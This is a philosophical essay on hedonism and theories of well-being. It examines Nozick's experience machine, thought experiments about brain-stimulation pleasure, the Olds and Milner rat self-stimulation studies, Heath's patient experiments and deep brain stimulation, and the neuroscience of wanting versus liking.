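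The philosopher Richard Kraut (2024) draws a stronger conclusion. He sees no value in virtue that is never active and involves no conscious thoughts, feelings or desires, and he thinks the same objection applies to knowledge, love and accomplishment. He says it would be better to count intellectual exploration, feelings of loving and being loved, and a sense of accomplishment, all of which are experiences. This is a mental-state theory but not hedonism, because it doesn't measure these experiences by how pleasant they are. It fits well with an example Hawkins mentions. In his final illness, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers that dulled his mind because he preferred to think in torment. A hedonist would have to show that this choice gave Freud more pleasure or less pain in the end, or else say he was mistaken about his own good.

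A hybrid theory values both certain goods and the experience of them. At the end of his discussion of the three accounts, Parfit suggested that what is good for people may be to have things such as knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them, and that either the having or the wanting may have little or no value without the other. A similar theory identifies well-being with enjoying things that are worth enjoying. Both theories can explain why a joyless scholar seems badly off, which is difficult to explain with a list of goods alone.

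These theories find different things missing from the two devices.

| Theory | Missing with the electrode | Missing on Nozick's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Objective list | Friends, achievements, new knowledge | The same, and true beliefs about one's own life |
| Rich experience | Any sense of exploring, loving or accomplishing | Nothing, if the machine is good enough |
| Hybrid | Anything much worth enjoying | The things that one seems to be enjoying |

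More theorists therefore object to the electrode than to the machine, though one who cared only about avoiding deception would accept the electrode and refuse the machine.

Hawkins points out that "contact with reality" can mean either that the facts are as we want them to be or that we know what they are. Suppose a woman wants her brother, who is abroad, to be safe. If only the facts matter, then as long as he is safe, she is equally well off whether or not she hears about it. If only knowledge matters, learning that he has died is as good for her as learning that he is safe. Neither view is very plausible alone, and a list theorist can accept both kinds of value. But anyone who says the machine's user has lost touch with reality should say which kind of contact they mean, since the user normally lacks both.

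### Two lives that feel the same

Hawkins thinks Nozick made his case harder to interpret by asking readers whether they would plug into the experience machine. She would refuse, because on the machine she would never find out what happened to the people she loves. But she would want to find out even if knowing were bad for her, so her refusal does not show that plugging in would be bad for her. Critics who use refusals as evidence against hedonism have to discount every motive of this kind. Hawkins doubts that they can tell which motives to discount unless they already have a theory of well-being.

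In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, the philosopher Roger Crisp (2006) compares two lives without asking anyone to choose between them. One person writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. Another has exactly the same experiences on a machine. Crisp was asking philosophers to take hedonism more seriously, but its opponents have found his comparison useful.

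In Hawkins's version, the two people are twins. Molly has a wonderful life and dies at a hundred. Polly is born a few minutes after Molly, and neuropsychologists immediately take her away and attach her to a machine that gives her a life indistinguishable from Molly's at every moment. She also dies content at a hundred, without ever learning the truth. Hawkins asks whether the two lives were equally good for the people who lived them.

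Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, recommends arguing directly from the answer:

1. Molly's life was better for her than Polly's was for Polly.
2. If hedonism is true, Molly's life was not better for her.
3. So hedonism is false.

Nobody has to wonder whether the machine will break down, because both lives are over and we know that it worked. Readers do not have to imagine giving up their own families, and Polly had no earlier life to give up. Both lives were excellent from the inside, so it also doesn't matter whether a life on the machine would be better than a life of poverty or torture. (Hawkins's version does have one distraction that Crisp's lacks, which is that somebody kidnapped Polly.)

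The philosopher Shelly Kagan gets a similar result without a machine. He describes a businessman who dies believing that he had a loving wife, adoring children, a successful company and the respect of his community. As Weijers and Nicholls (2018) retell the story, the man's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had stolen so much that the company was about to go bankrupt. Another businessman had the same experiences, but everything he believed was true. Most people think the second man had the better life.

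Nozick gave a similar example in 1989, asking whether we would want our children to have happy lives full of deceptions they never detected. The philosopher Kieran Setiya applies the same test to the machine, saying that you would not wish it on someone you love, "to be imprisoned in a vat, alone forever, duped". That is persuasive, but imprisonment, solitude and deception are different misfortunes, and a reader could object to the first two without caring whether experiences are accurate.

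The cases of the businessman and the twins are more convincing together than separately. The people around the businessman treat him badly, so some of our pity for him may be anger at them. No one betrays Polly, whose false beliefs come from a machine, but her case is so strange that readers may not trust their reactions to it. If the life with false beliefs seems worse in both cases, neither betrayal nor strangeness can be the whole explanation. Lin thinks such intuitions give us some reason to reject hedonism, but not a decisive one.

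### Admiration and free goods

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, two utilitarians sympathetic to hedonism, reply that we morally approve of a person who makes real discoveries because that person, unlike someone on a machine, contributes to the world. They think this approval influences our judgement about which life is better for the person living it.

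We can test this by changing the details. If Molly's discoveries burn in a fire before anybody reads them, and she otherwise does no more good for others than Polly does, but she still seems better off, then moral approval is not the whole explanation. We can also suppose that the two businessmen employed the same number of people and gave the same amount to charity. It is then hard to see what the deceived man did to deserve less moral approval. A hedonist might say that we find his life undignified, as Heathwood does about deceived lives, but that is a different explanation from moral approval.

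Weijers and Nicholls have an objection that applies to both cases. They score each life out of ten for experience and for contact with reality. The real life gets 7 and 9, and the life on the machine gets 7 and 1. They call the extra reality a "freebie" because choosing it means giving up no experience. A reasonable person is never certain of hedonism, and anyone with the slightest doubt should choose the real life as a precaution. *The freebie problem* (2018) argues that this flaw makes all comparisons of this kind unsuitable for finding out what we value.

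Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that reality matters, and that if it does, each point of it is worth as much as a point of experience. If both lives score 7 for experience and the real life scores 8 points higher for reality, the real life has an expected advantage of 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 points. She therefore prefers it, although she is 99 per cent sure that reality is worthless. If the machine's score for experience rises to 8, she would choose the real life only if she thought there was more than a 12.5 per cent chance that reality mattered, since 8 × 0.125 = 1. We learn much more about her values from her choice when she has to give up some experience to live the real life.

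The same kind of argument can be made against other theories. Weijers and Nicholls imagine two lives that satisfy the same desires equally well, one happy and the other miserable. Even a committed desire theorist should choose the happy one, but this doesn't refute the desire theory.

This is a good objection to using people's choices as evidence, but a weaker one to Lin's argument, which relies on a judgement. Someone who is nearly sure that a lottery ticket is worthless may accept it as a gift, but she will not say that it is worth money. Similarly, a nearly convinced hedonist can prefer Molly's life and still say that the two lives were probably equally good. If people sincerely judge that Molly's was better, caution does not explain that judgement. Weijers and Nicholls think that choosing a life is usually the same as intuitively valuing it more highly, which seems hasty. They have a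 stronger point about surveys such as Rowland's, which did not let people say that the lives were equal.

Their remedy is to ask people to rate a very happy life on a machine and a slightly happy real one, each from 1 to 10. Favouring the real life then means giving up some happiness. But a person who thinks that reality matters a little could rate the machine life higher and still reject hedonism. Comparing lives with identical experiences is a better way to test whether reality matters at all, though a trade like this one is better for testing how much it matters.

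### Whether it matters that a world is virtual

Crisp later came to think that Nozick's experience machine had distracted everybody. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, he observes that its user has no real friends or achievements because the machine only plays back experiences that other people have had. But a better machine could create a single virtual world where many users would meet, make choices and get things done. Climbing the virtual Kilimanjaro would take as much planning and skill as climbing the real mountain, and would involve similar difficulties and risks.

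If Ruth lived in such a world, she could write her novel sentence by sentence, and other people could read it. Her friends would be real people who liked her. She would have most of what she wanted and most of what is on Parfit's list. Crisp concludes that hedonism's fault, if it has one, is that it leaves out goods such as friendship and understanding. Philosophers had made this objection for thousands of years without using the example of a machine. Crisp finds it hard to see why being in the real world should matter as well.

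The philosopher David Chalmers has discussed the related question of whether people in a simulation can have true beliefs. When someone in a simulation thinks there is milk in the fridge, she may be thinking about simulated milk, in which case she may be right. She could then still have everyday knowledge.

Nozick had considered a shared machine in 1989. He agreed that it might be less objectionable if everyone's experiences were coordinated, but he still objected because he thought we want our world to be actual as well as shared. His view is most plausible for people whose work is about the world itself. A physicist who spent her life studying the shared world would discover only the rules its designers chose, and if she took them for the laws of nature, she would have failed at what she most wanted to do. A novelist or a mountaineer would lose much less.

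Crisp seems to be right that most of what Polly's life lacks is not reality as such. If all her friends had been other users, the difference between her life and Molly's would seem much smaller. This makes virtual worlds easier to accept, but not the surgeon's electrode, because it provides no world at all.

### When enough pleasure outweighs everything else

Even if hedonism is false, it doesn't follow that the woman should refuse the electrode. Hawkins stresses that rejecting mental-state theories means only denying that life on the machine is the best life, which leaves open how good it is. Her students often suggest that a homeless orphan with little hope of a better life would do well to plug in, and many philosophers who reject hedonism would agree.

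The same is true of people with better lives, if pleasure is one good among several and has no upper limit. In the earlier example, the woman's ordinary life contained 467,200 units of pleasure, and twenty years of stimulation at +8 gave her 934,400. If the friendship, knowledge and achievement in her ordinary life add a million units, its total rises to 1,467,200 and she should refuse stimulation at +8. But twenty years contain 116,800 waking hours, so the stimulated life is better again at any intensity above about +12.6. If the other goods are worth ten million units, the required intensity is about +90. A list theorist who simply adds up the goods therefore has to accept that she should choose stimulation if it is intense enough.

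Lengthening a life can increase its total pleasure, just as a stronger current can. De Lazari-Radek's *O dwóch zarzutach przeciwko hedonizmowi* ("On Two Objections to Hedonism") retells Crisp's story of an angel who offers a soul the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. The oyster has only mild pleasures, like those of a drunk person floating in a warm bath. Haydn will die at 77, but the oyster can live as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life is worth a million units and each year of the oyster's is worth one, the oyster's life is better once it lasts more than a million years. Hedonists have to accept this, but so does anyone who thinks that each additional year of mild pleasure adds the same amount of value.

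Even Nozick allowed for such trades. He thought people would accept somewhat less total happiness for a life that got better over time instead of worse, but that they might choose differently if the declining life contained vastly more happiness.

One way to avoid these results is to cap how much pleasure can contribute to a life. If the cap is 600,000 units, the stimulated life is worth 600,000 however strong the current is, and the woman should keep her ordinary life. Someone with few friends and little pleasure might still do better with the electrode, which seems reasonable.

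But once a person reaches the cap, more pleasure does her no good. Pain is a further problem. If the cap applies to pleasure minus pain, a woman with 934,400 units of pleasure could suffer 334,400 units of pain and be no worse off. If pain counts separately and has no cap, enough pain would outweigh any amount of pleasure. Some people believe this anyway, but a list theorist may not want to accept it merely to avoid recommending the electrode. The first problem is less severe if, instead of a cap, each unit of pleasure adds less to well-being than the one before. But a massage would still benefit a happy person less than an unhappy one, even if they enjoyed it equally.

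Another solution is a priority rule, on which no amount of pleasure can outweigh any loss of friendship or knowledge. This rules out the electrode, but also too much else. A reader of Crisp's essay asked what knowledge could outweigh a severe migraine. If the rule covers pain as well as pleasure, almost any knowledge would. Freud made such a choice at the end of his life, but few people would think a student with toothache should refuse a painkiller whenever it might keep her from reading a page. The rule would also make pleasure nearly irrelevant in practice, since almost every decision has some small chance of affecting our knowledge or friendships.

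A theorist can limit the rule to a decent minimum of friendship and knowledge. No amount of pleasure would then justify falling below the minimum, but above it pleasure could be weighed against friendship and knowledge as usual. This is more sensible, but it makes the exact position of the minimum extremely important. A small loss that took someone just below it would outweigh any amount of pleasure, while a slightly smaller loss that left them at or above it would not.

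The remaining possibility is that pleasure benefits us only when it fits its object. This is consistent with hybrid theories and with Nozick, who wanted people to have "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". It also explains what is wrong with the electrode better than a cap does, because the woman would be ecstatic about almost nothing.

However, discounting unfitting pleasure is not enough. If the woman's pleasure counts for a tenth of its intensity, the surgeon can turn up the current until the pleasure is ten times as intense. Her pleasure must count for nothing, or for less and less as it grows, as on the version of Feldman's theory that adjusts for desert. If it counts for nothing, the theorist has to explain why a warm bath or a massage still does people good, and why a migraine is bad for the person who has it, since none of these feelings is a fitting response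 to anything. Perhaps only pleasure has to be fitting to count, but the theorist would then have to defend treating pain differently.

If the theorist says instead that each object deserves only so much delight, he brings back the cap but applies it to each thing a person enjoys rather than to her whole life. This is an improvement, because she can always gain by finding something new that is worth enjoying, but gains very little by taking more and more delight in the same sensation.

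A list theorist can also do without a cap, a priority rule or a condition of fittingness, and accept that strong enough stimulation would produce enough pleasure to outweigh the loss of everything else. This is easier to accept if no real device comes close to producing that much pleasure. If the other goods are worth a million units, the surgeon would have to make every waking hour for twenty years more than six times as pleasant as an ordinary one.

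## What brain stimulation does to wanting and to pleasure

The surgeon in the thought experiment simply promises that the current will bring intense pleasure. A real device would have to produce that pleasure, and most people who expect one to do so are thinking of some famous experiments on rats.

### Olds and Milner's rats

In the account that appears as HedWeb's *James Olds*, James Olds recalls that his group at McGill University had planned to explore a part of the brain that controls sleep. Then a rat kept going back to the corner where it had received a current through its brain. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, by Olds and Peter Milner (1954), reported experiments in which rats could switch on the current themselves. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the rats pressed a lever continually for a brief pulse to the septal area,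 towards the front of the brain, with no other reward.

In the experiments Olds (1958) describes in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, each step on a pedal sent a current to the tips of two silver wires in a rat's brain. The current lasted at most half a second, so the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get more. The pedal stood in front of the only opening in the box, so even without current a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, the rate depended on where in the brain the wires ended.

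| Site of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area | about 3,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Part of the midbrain tegmentum | up to 7,000 |

The effect of stimulation depended on the electrode's site. Of 76 electrodes in an early experiment, 36 made the rats return to the pedal for more stimulation, 11 made them avoid the pedal, and 29 had no effect on their behavior.

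Olds wondered whether being shut in a small box made the rats press compulsively, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. Hungry rats learned the maze for the current almost as fast as other hungry rats learned it for food. The rats running for current averaged over 100 seconds on the first run of the first day and 12 seconds on the first run of the fourth day, before they had received any current that day. Olds also made rats cross an electrified grid to reach the next pedal. They endured far more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal.

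These tests show that the rats remembered the current, knew where to find it, and would suffer to get it. They may not have enjoyed it, since an animal could learn a maze to reach something it craved but did not enjoy. Enjoyment was still a natural conclusion to draw, and Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the 1954 paper with bringing pleasure into the brain. The paper's title mentions only positive reinforcement, which means anything that makes an animal repeat what it has just done.

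The rate of pressing is also a poor measure of how good the current feels, if it feels good at all. Olds inferred that the top rate at a site probably depends on how many "reward" cells surround the tip of the wire. Sensory cues also affect how much animals respond. *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement* (2024) describes rats that poked their noses into a port to stimulate their own dopamine neurons with a laser. Rats that also got a sensory cue made many more extra pokes, which produced nothing, than rats that got the laser alone. Perhaps the cue made the stimulation more pleasant, but it may only have strengthened the urge to poke.

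### Whether rats starve for stimulation

In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) tested hungry rats that could press one bar for food and another for brain stimulation. They reported that some neglected the food and starved themselves. One explanation was that the stimulation upset the rats' metabolism or switched off their hunger, in which case they were not really choosing it over food.

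Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested that explanation. They gave 16 rats access to water for only half an hour a day, during which the rats could press one lever for water and another for stimulation. Later they repeated the test with food. Eight rats almost completely neglected the water, and the same eight neglected the food. The other eight kept eating and drinking at a steady rate.

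The experimenters had recorded when each rat stimulated itself. They then disconnected the stimulation lever and played the same pattern of current back into the rat's brain while it worked for food or water. This stimulation did not reduce its eating or drinking. The rats were still hungry and thirsty and able to work for food and water, but when they had to choose, they went to the stimulation lever.

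Whether a rat neglected food and water seems to have depended on where its electrode was. Seven of the eight that did so had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and the eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons begin. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle. The rats also had only half an hour a day at the levers, for four days in each test, so the results show how they divided limited time between two levers. They do not show that a rat with food always in reach would starve.

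*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015) claims to refute this idea. It reports that rats lost weight when continuous stimulation of the same bundle began, but that their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose, although the stimulation went on for up to six weeks. This is good evidence that the current itself does not starve a rat, but it is not evidence against Rossi and Stutz, because these rats did not have to press for the current and so never had to choose between it and a meal. Rossi and Stutz's rats also ate when they received stimulation without having to press for it.

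### What patients said

Some people have described how brain stimulation feels, which rats cannot do. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes into the brains of psychiatric patients in the 1950s. He thought schizophrenia was a disorder of emotion and that stimulating regions connected with emotion might relieve it. According to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* (2021), the patients felt pleasure when he stimulated the septal area, but they did not get much better, and many had complications such as infections and seizures.

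In 1963 Heath described two patients who could choose among several buttons that stimulated their brains. One, who had narcolepsy, said that the button for the septal region felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. He explained that he pressed it frantically to try to reach the orgasm, but he never did, and trying sometimes made him nervous. The other patient, who had epilepsy, pressed one button more than any other even though it irritated him, because it almost brought back a memory that he was trying to recall. Someone who only counted presses would have wrongly concluded that he enjoyed this button most.

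Heath's best-known patient was a young man he called B-19, whom he and Charles Moan described in 1972. B-19 pressed his button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they took it away. Heath and Moan reported that he felt pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. His rate of 500 presses an hour was well below that of many of Olds's rats, but we can infer little from this about how he or the rats felt.

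Few people would defend these experiments now. B-19 was a gay man and a depressed psychiatric patient, and Moan and Heath stimulated his brain to try to make him heterosexual. As part of the treatment, they arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute while they recorded his brain activity. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (2014) presents another experiment by Heath's group as a clear example of mind control. In that experiment, a 35-year-old man had electrodes in eight brain structures, and the researchers kept changing which of them his lever and button activated.

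The 1972 report has weaknesses as evidence that are separate from its ethical faults. It describes one man, who was ill, and the people who interpreted his behaviour already believed that they were stimulating a pleasure centre. His words are still some evidence, but much weaker evidence than retellings of the story suggest.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a better-documented case, a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her right thalamus to treat chronic pain. According to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she soon found that it also produced erotic sensations. She would run it continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum and add short bursts at full strength, which aroused her but did not bring her to orgasm.

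At the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged her family to keep it away from her, then demanded it back. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

Her case partly supports the hedonist's argument, because the pleasure seems to have been real, at least at first. But her life was clearly not going well, and by her own account she partly wanted to escape it.

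### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain behaviour like hers by distinguishing wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure taken in it. The two usually go together, but different brain systems produce them, and it is possible to change one without changing the other.

To show this, experimenters need to measure wanting and liking separately. They measure wanting by how hard an animal will work, and liking by watching its face. A rat that tastes sugar licks its lips, and one that tastes something bitter gapes and shakes its head. Human babies react in much the same way, which is a reason to think the reactions have something to do with pleasure.

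Wanting depends heavily on dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. According to the review *On the physiology of jouissance*, interfering with dopamine does not change how rats react to the taste of sugar, and raising dopamine transmission is not enough to make people feel pleasure. Yet stimulating dopamine neurons is enough to make an animal press a lever. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013) describes mice with a light-sensitive protein in those neurons, which let a laser activate them without activating neighbouring neurons. The mice quickly learned to press a lever that turned on the laser. When the experimenters switched which lever did this, the three mice they tested changed levers too.

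If dopamine can make an animal press a lever without making it like anything more, then Olds's rats may have craved the current without enjoying it. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found more direct evidence in 1991. They used electrodes in the hypothalamus to make rats eat, and watched the rats' faces while the current was on. The rats did not seem to like the taste of food any more than they had without the current.

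This evidence is incomplete because the sugar test measures how much a rat likes a taste, and a rat might enjoy the current itself without finding its food any tastier. Patients' reports also make it hard to believe that stimulation never feels good. It seems most likely that the classic electrodes produced a good deal of wanting and, at some sites in some people, some pleasure, and that nobody can tell how much of each from the pressing.

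Experimenters can increase liking, but only at a few small sites. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, contrasts the large, robust system for wanting with the small, fragile circuits for liking. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015) locates these "hedonic hotspots" in deep brain structures such as the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum. Stimulation may raise or lower an animal's liking, or change its wanting instead, depending on the exact site. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation in the Nucleus Accumbens for Binge Eating Disorder*, a tiny injection of an opioid-like drug at the right spot in the nucleus accumbens doubles or triples a rat's positive reactions to sweetness.

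That is the best evidence that a device could act directly on pleasure. It does not show that the rat feels two or three times as much pleasure, since lip-licking may not increase in proportion to feeling. It also shows an increase in the rat's liking for sugar, so these experiments do not contradict Brentano's view that pleasure always has an object.

### Whether the pleasure fades, and how great it is

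Enthusiasts for stimulation, including Ng and Pearce, think its pleasure would never wear off. Olds's results explain why. Rats given an hour a day with the pedal pressed it at the same rate for months. When rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus could press it day and night, they continued until they were exhausted. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

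But Olds also found that rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down. One rat pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had all 24. So the claim is false for some sites even if pressing is a perfect measure of pleasure.

If pressing mostly measures wanting, the claim loses its support at the other sites as well. In *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus*, rats stimulated themselves more after long experience with the laser than before it. The study treats this increase as a change in motivation, though it might look like the opposite of tolerance. Similarly, Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction predicts that with repeated drug use, an addict's wanting becomes more sensitive, while the pleasure may stay the same or fade. Portenoy's patient tampered with her stimulator to get more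 current, but we can't tell from her behaviour whether she was getting less pleasure from the old setting or craved the stimulation more.

The claim that stimulation is the greatest possible pleasure rests mainly on the finding that some rats prefer it to food. Preferring it to food for half an hour a day does not show that it is better than everything else, and rats do not even choose as much of it as they can get. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that each delivered a pulse. One lever also raised the current a little, and the other lowered it. The rats switched between them and kept the current within a fairly narrow range for hours. If a stronger current always felt better, they should have stayed at the lever that raised it.

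Two of the patients whose feelings we know most about compared the stimulation to sexual arousal that stopped short of orgasm. That may be very pleasant, but it can hardly be the greatest pleasure possible if an ordinary orgasm is more pleasant. Nothing in this record resembles the surgeon's electrode.

### Stimulation as a treatment for depression

In modern deep brain stimulation, a battery-powered device, usually implanted in the chest, sends a current through electrodes in the brain. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. *Update on Neuromodulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2015) describes several targets that researchers have tried for severe depression. Animals will work for a current in two of these targets, the nucleus accumbens and a branch of the medial forebrain bundle.

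The trials aim to return patients to an ordinary mood rather than to produce bliss, and even by that standard the results have been mixed. In the largest controlled trial, which Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues published in 2017, 60 patients received active stimulation of a different target, beneath the front of the corpus callosum, and 30 had the implant with the current off. After six months, 20 per cent of the patients receiving stimulation had improved enough to count as responders, compared with 17 per cent of those with the current off. Many patients improved later, but by then everyone was receiving stimulation, so there was no comparison group.

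Some patients dislike the effects of stimulation. *Losing Meaning*, a philosophical paper on these treatments, mentions reports of alienation, impulsiveness, loss of vitality, and "feeling like a robot", though researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether the stimulation causes it. Doctors can turn the stimulation off, which is an advantage over older operations. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) contrasts it with the lobotomy, which is irreversible. The woman considering the surgeon's offer might reasonably ask for a trial period, although Portenoy's patient could also have turned her stimulator off.

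In 2012, Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed the case most interesting to a hedonist. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. As his doctors raised the voltage, he became happier and less anxious, until the feeling overwhelmed him at the strongest setting. They chose a moderate setting. He felt well the next day, but he asked them to turn it up so that he could be a little happier for a few weeks, and they refused.

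His request is better evidence of pleasure than any amount of pressing, because he was calm, remembered how each setting had felt, and could explain what he wanted. He also did not ask for the maximum, which fits what Stein and Ray's rats did. A hedonist can fairly complain that the doctors had no good reason to stop at ordinary happiness if a bit more would not have harmed the patient. But we can't tell from a few minutes of euphoria and one request the next morning how he would have felt after a month.

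### Craving and the theories of well-being

If an electrode produced only craving, a hedonist should regard it as worthless, or worse if the craving were unpleasant. By the earlier calculation, the woman would give up an ordinary life at +2 an hour for one at zero or below. An objective-list theorist would agree, since the woman would lose her friends and her work without even gaining pleasure.

Some desire theories, by contrast, infer preferences from choices, as economists often do, and so imply that the rats that left their food for the current did what was best for them. If we also measure well-being by adding up satisfied desires, someone who pressed a button once a second for eight hours a day would add 28,800 satisfied desires to their total each day.

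Portenoy's patient is a difficult case for this kind of theory because her choices conflicted. She revealed a preference for the current when she reached for the dial, and a preference for being without it when she gave the stimulator to her family. We can't decide from her choices alone which preference shows what was good for her.

Heathwood argues that the theory relies on the wrong sense of "desire". He borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who imagines that he badly wants to go for a walk in the country when a note arrives from a lonely, depressed friend. He visits the friend instead, with a sinking heart. In one sense he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk, since he freely chose it. But he could also truthfully say that he had not wanted to go at all. Heathwood calls the first kind of desire behavioural, meaning only a disposition to act. The other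 kind is genuine attraction, where a person finds something appealing and looks forward to it with some enthusiasm. Heathwood thinks that only this kind matters for well-being.

Heathwood defends the distinction with the case of a smoker who quits and spends a month fighting the urge to smoke. At every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, so a theory based on behavioural desire implies that he is having a good month. He would say it was miserable. A theory based on genuine attraction fits his judgment better, because smoking appealed to him all month and he never got to do it.

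He also discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man whose strange state makes him turn on any radio he sees. The man does not want to listen to anything, and the sound does not please him. It is hard to believe that turning on each radio makes his life a little better. If the electrode made the woman press a button in this way, her 28,800 successful presses a day would be worth nothing to her.

One might object that this excludes too much. A being could have goals but find nothing appealing, and play chess to win as a chess computer does. Heathwood accepts that neither winning nor anything else would benefit this being, because it would not mind losing. *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* proposes a variation in which a desire counts if and only if something about its object attracts the person. Both views imply that the man with the radios does not benefit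 from satisfying his desire.

A theory that counts attraction might not dismiss the rats' wanting. As Berridge and Robinson describe it, wanting is more than a disposition to act, because it also makes a reward seem magnetic. Olds wrote that after a single shock at the best sites a rat began to "search and pursue eagerly", which sounds more like enthusiasm than like a mere disposition to turn on radios. Someone who craves a drug she no longer enjoys may also feel strongly drawn to it, so the theory might still count her craving.

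Heathwood can respond to this, but his response depends on his account of pleasure as wanting something while believing that one has it. On that account, someone who gets the current, knows that she is getting it, and feels no pleasure is not genuinely attracted to it while she has it. She may have been attracted only to the next press.

That is a plausible description of some addicts. But a neuroscientist might say the experiments show that people can be strongly attracted to something, have it, and still not enjoy it, so pleasure must be something other than wanting what one has. Heathwood has to answer that wanting in the neuroscientists' sense is not the kind of desire he means. He can say this, and he does not claim that his distinction matches theirs. But then he can no longer use behaviour, or even a feeling of being drawn to something, as a reliable sign that getting it would do a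 person good.

### What a better device would have to do

A pleasure machine may still be possible, but it would have to be much more precise than an electrode. The wires in Olds's rats excited cells up to at least half a millimetre away in every direction, and a hotspot in a rat's brain is only about a millimetre across. Even at the settings doctors commonly use, deep brain stimulation affects a fairly large volume of tissue and changes activity in regions far from the target.

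Newer methods are more selective. *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode and Potentiate Sucrose's Palatability* (2021) describes mice in which a laser activated just one type of cell in the hypothalamus. The mice would work for the laser alone. It also made them drink more sugar water but did not make them drink bitter quinine, which suggests that it did not simply drive them to consume whatever was in front of them. The study concludes that the cells make sugar taste better. Drinking more of something does not prove greater enjoyment, for the same reasons that pressing a lever does not, but methods like this could eventually separate the cells that produce liking from those that produce wanting.

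Someone using a device that acted only on liking would enjoy the current very much while it was on but feel no special pull towards it when it was off. She might forget to use it. She would show none of the frantic pressing that first persuaded people that stimulation was pleasant, and if she decided to keep using the device, it would have to be because she remembered that it had felt good.

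## What refusals of the experience machine show

No existing device gives pleasure reliably enough for researchers to offer it to people and see who accepts, so they have asked about imaginary devices, usually Nozick's. Most people say they would refuse to plug in, and for decades philosophers thought this refuted hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dan Weijers compiled a partial list of 28 scholars who had written that the machine refutes hedonism. Since about 2010, several philosophers, Weijers among them, have run surveys to find out why people refuse.

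### From choice to value

The simplest version of the argument fails because the fact that most people would refuse to plug in does not show that contact with reality is good for people in itself. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't care about money need not be making a mistake. People also turn down things that would do them good, such as a trip to the dentist.

As Bramble reconstructs it, Nozick's objection starts from the judgement that plugging in would not be best for us. Bramble points out that Nozick did not infer what is good for us from what we would choose, so the objection does not depend on how many people would refuse.

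In *The Experience Machine Deconstructed* (2008), Harriet Baber objects that anyone who treats a person's choice as settling what is good for her has already assumed a preference account. The thought experiment therefore can't be evidence for that account or a fair test of hedonism. The assumption would also imply that the machine is good for the minority who would accept it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an inference to the best explanation instead. Many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation may be that reality is good for them. This version seems to avoid Baber's complaint because it treats people's attitudes as evidence of what is good for them, rather than as what makes it good. Similarly, ten people's reports of hearing a bang are evidence that there was one, even though the reports did not cause it.

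The argument has two steps. The first takes people's refusal to enter the machine as evidence that they care about living in reality, and the second concludes from this that living in reality is good for them. Surveys can test the first step but provide little support for the second, which a hedonist may reject even if everyone cares about living in reality.

### How many people refuse, and the reasons they give

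In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers put Nozick's 1974 offer to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 of them (84 per cent) refused. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter description in 2018, 71 per cent of their participants refused. Philosophers answered similarly in the 2020 survey reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. When asked whether they would enter, 77 per cent of the 1,642 respondents accepted or leaned towards "no", and 13 per cent accepted or leaned towards "yes".

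Weijers also asked his students for their reasons. About a third of those who refused seemed to reject something Nozick stipulates. They worried, for instance, that the machine would break down or be less pleasant than promised. Weijers attributed another tenth of the refusals to overactive imagination, because these students called the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia fairly objects that artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing the machine.

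Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, explains why telling people to ignore a risk, such as the experience machine malfunctioning, may not work. People make quick intuitive judgements by comparing a new situation with ones they remember, including times when computers crashed.

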